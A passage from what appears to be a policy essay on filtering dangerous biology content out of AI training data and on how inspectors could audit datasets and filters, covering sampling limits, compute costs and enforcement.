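This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain, but it has limits. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered one. No model withstood further training combined with such a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much training. They expect an attacker to have more trouble getting good training material, since creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000.

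The models were small, and multiple-choice questions measure knowledge of facts rather than the ability to make a weapon. Even so, the experiment changed a specific kind of knowledge while holding compute fixed.

### Why content is easier to specify

A rule on general data quality would have to specify a model size, a training budget, a set of tests and a reference dataset. An inspector can apply a rule on content without knowing how useful any document is for training. Such a rule needs a subject, a way to recognise documents about it and a limit on how many may remain in the dataset. President Biden's 2023 executive order used subject matter rather than quality when it set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

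Someone would still have to define the subject. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by adopting an existing set of questions, but a law would have to separate dangerous virology from the virology that vaccine researchers need. Any word list broad enough to catch most of the dangerous papers will also catch many harmless ones. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the study, suggests a partial remedy for models that a company runs itself. The company would train the model without the material, then let trusted users connect it to a database that contains it.

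Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Li and colleagues found that some toxic text in pretraining made models easier to detoxify later, which looks like the opposite of the biology result. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model needs no rare facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, a content rule could work for pathogens and chemical weapons but not for toxicity. It might also fail for hacking, because many of the skills overlap with ordinary programming, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test this.

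### Inspecting data and filters

Someone would have to check compliance with any of these rules, and testing the finished model is not enough, because a model may have trained on a document without ever reproducing it. Shen and colleagues set out what access an inspector would need for different purposes. An inspector can learn from written descriptions which steps a developer says it took to improve its data, but needs the processing code to confirm that it took them. Checking whether the data represents some population requires a large random sample or the whole dataset. They find that existing policy often doesn't require the access needed for a full check.

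A random sample is good for estimating common properties but nearly useless for finding rare ones. If 5 per cent of 10,000 sampled documents are medical, the share in the whole dataset is very likely between 4.6 and 5.4 per cent. But if one document in a million described how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the final Olmo 3 mix, with 3.15 billion web documents, would contain about 3,150 such documents. A sample of 10,000 would have only a 1 per cent chance of including any.

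An inspector looking for dangerous content would therefore have to search the whole dataset, but this would take far less compute than training. The *Deep Ignorance* filter took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours. At the same rate, searching the 15.6 trillion tokens used for the largest Llama 3 model would take about 80,000 chip-hours, compared with about 25 million to train it.

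An inspector could also test the filter by hiding known documents in a batch of web pages, as the Gaperon team did with exam questions, and counting how many get through. This works for a content rule because the right answer for each hidden document is known. A general quality filter has no agreed right answer, so the inspector could confirm that the developer ran the filter it described, but not that the filter was good.

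A regulator could test whether the filter improved the data by requiring controlled training runs with a fixed design, reference dataset and set of tests. But small runs don't reliably predict how a full-size model will perform, and developers would start choosing data that did well in the official comparison. Such runs are more useful for investigating a particular claim, such as a company's statement that a new dataset halved its compute needs, than for setting a legal limit.

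All these checks work only if the developer hands over the data it actually used. An inspector can test whether a model predicts the disclosed documents better than similar documents it never trained on. If it does, that is some evidence that the disclosed documents were in the training set. Finding what the developer left out is much harder, because the inspector has to know what to look for. Records that the developer creates and an auditor checks during training would be stronger evidence than a dataset the developer supplies a year later.

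Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publishing details of training data than to letting an inspector see them. xAI sued over AB 2013, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech, in violation of the US Constitution. A federal court in California ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. Supporters of the law warn in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that any federal disclosure law would probably face the same challenge. An inspector who works on the company's premises and publishes only a finding would reveal far less, but the public would have to trust the inspector.

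The inspector would also need staff and money. Shen and colleagues compare data disclosure with food labelling, where the US Food and Drug Administration found in 1994 that 48 per cent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Vitamin content is also easier to check than data quality because it has agreed units and laboratory tests. Shen and colleagues recommend that legislators put one agency in charge of enforcement, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation.
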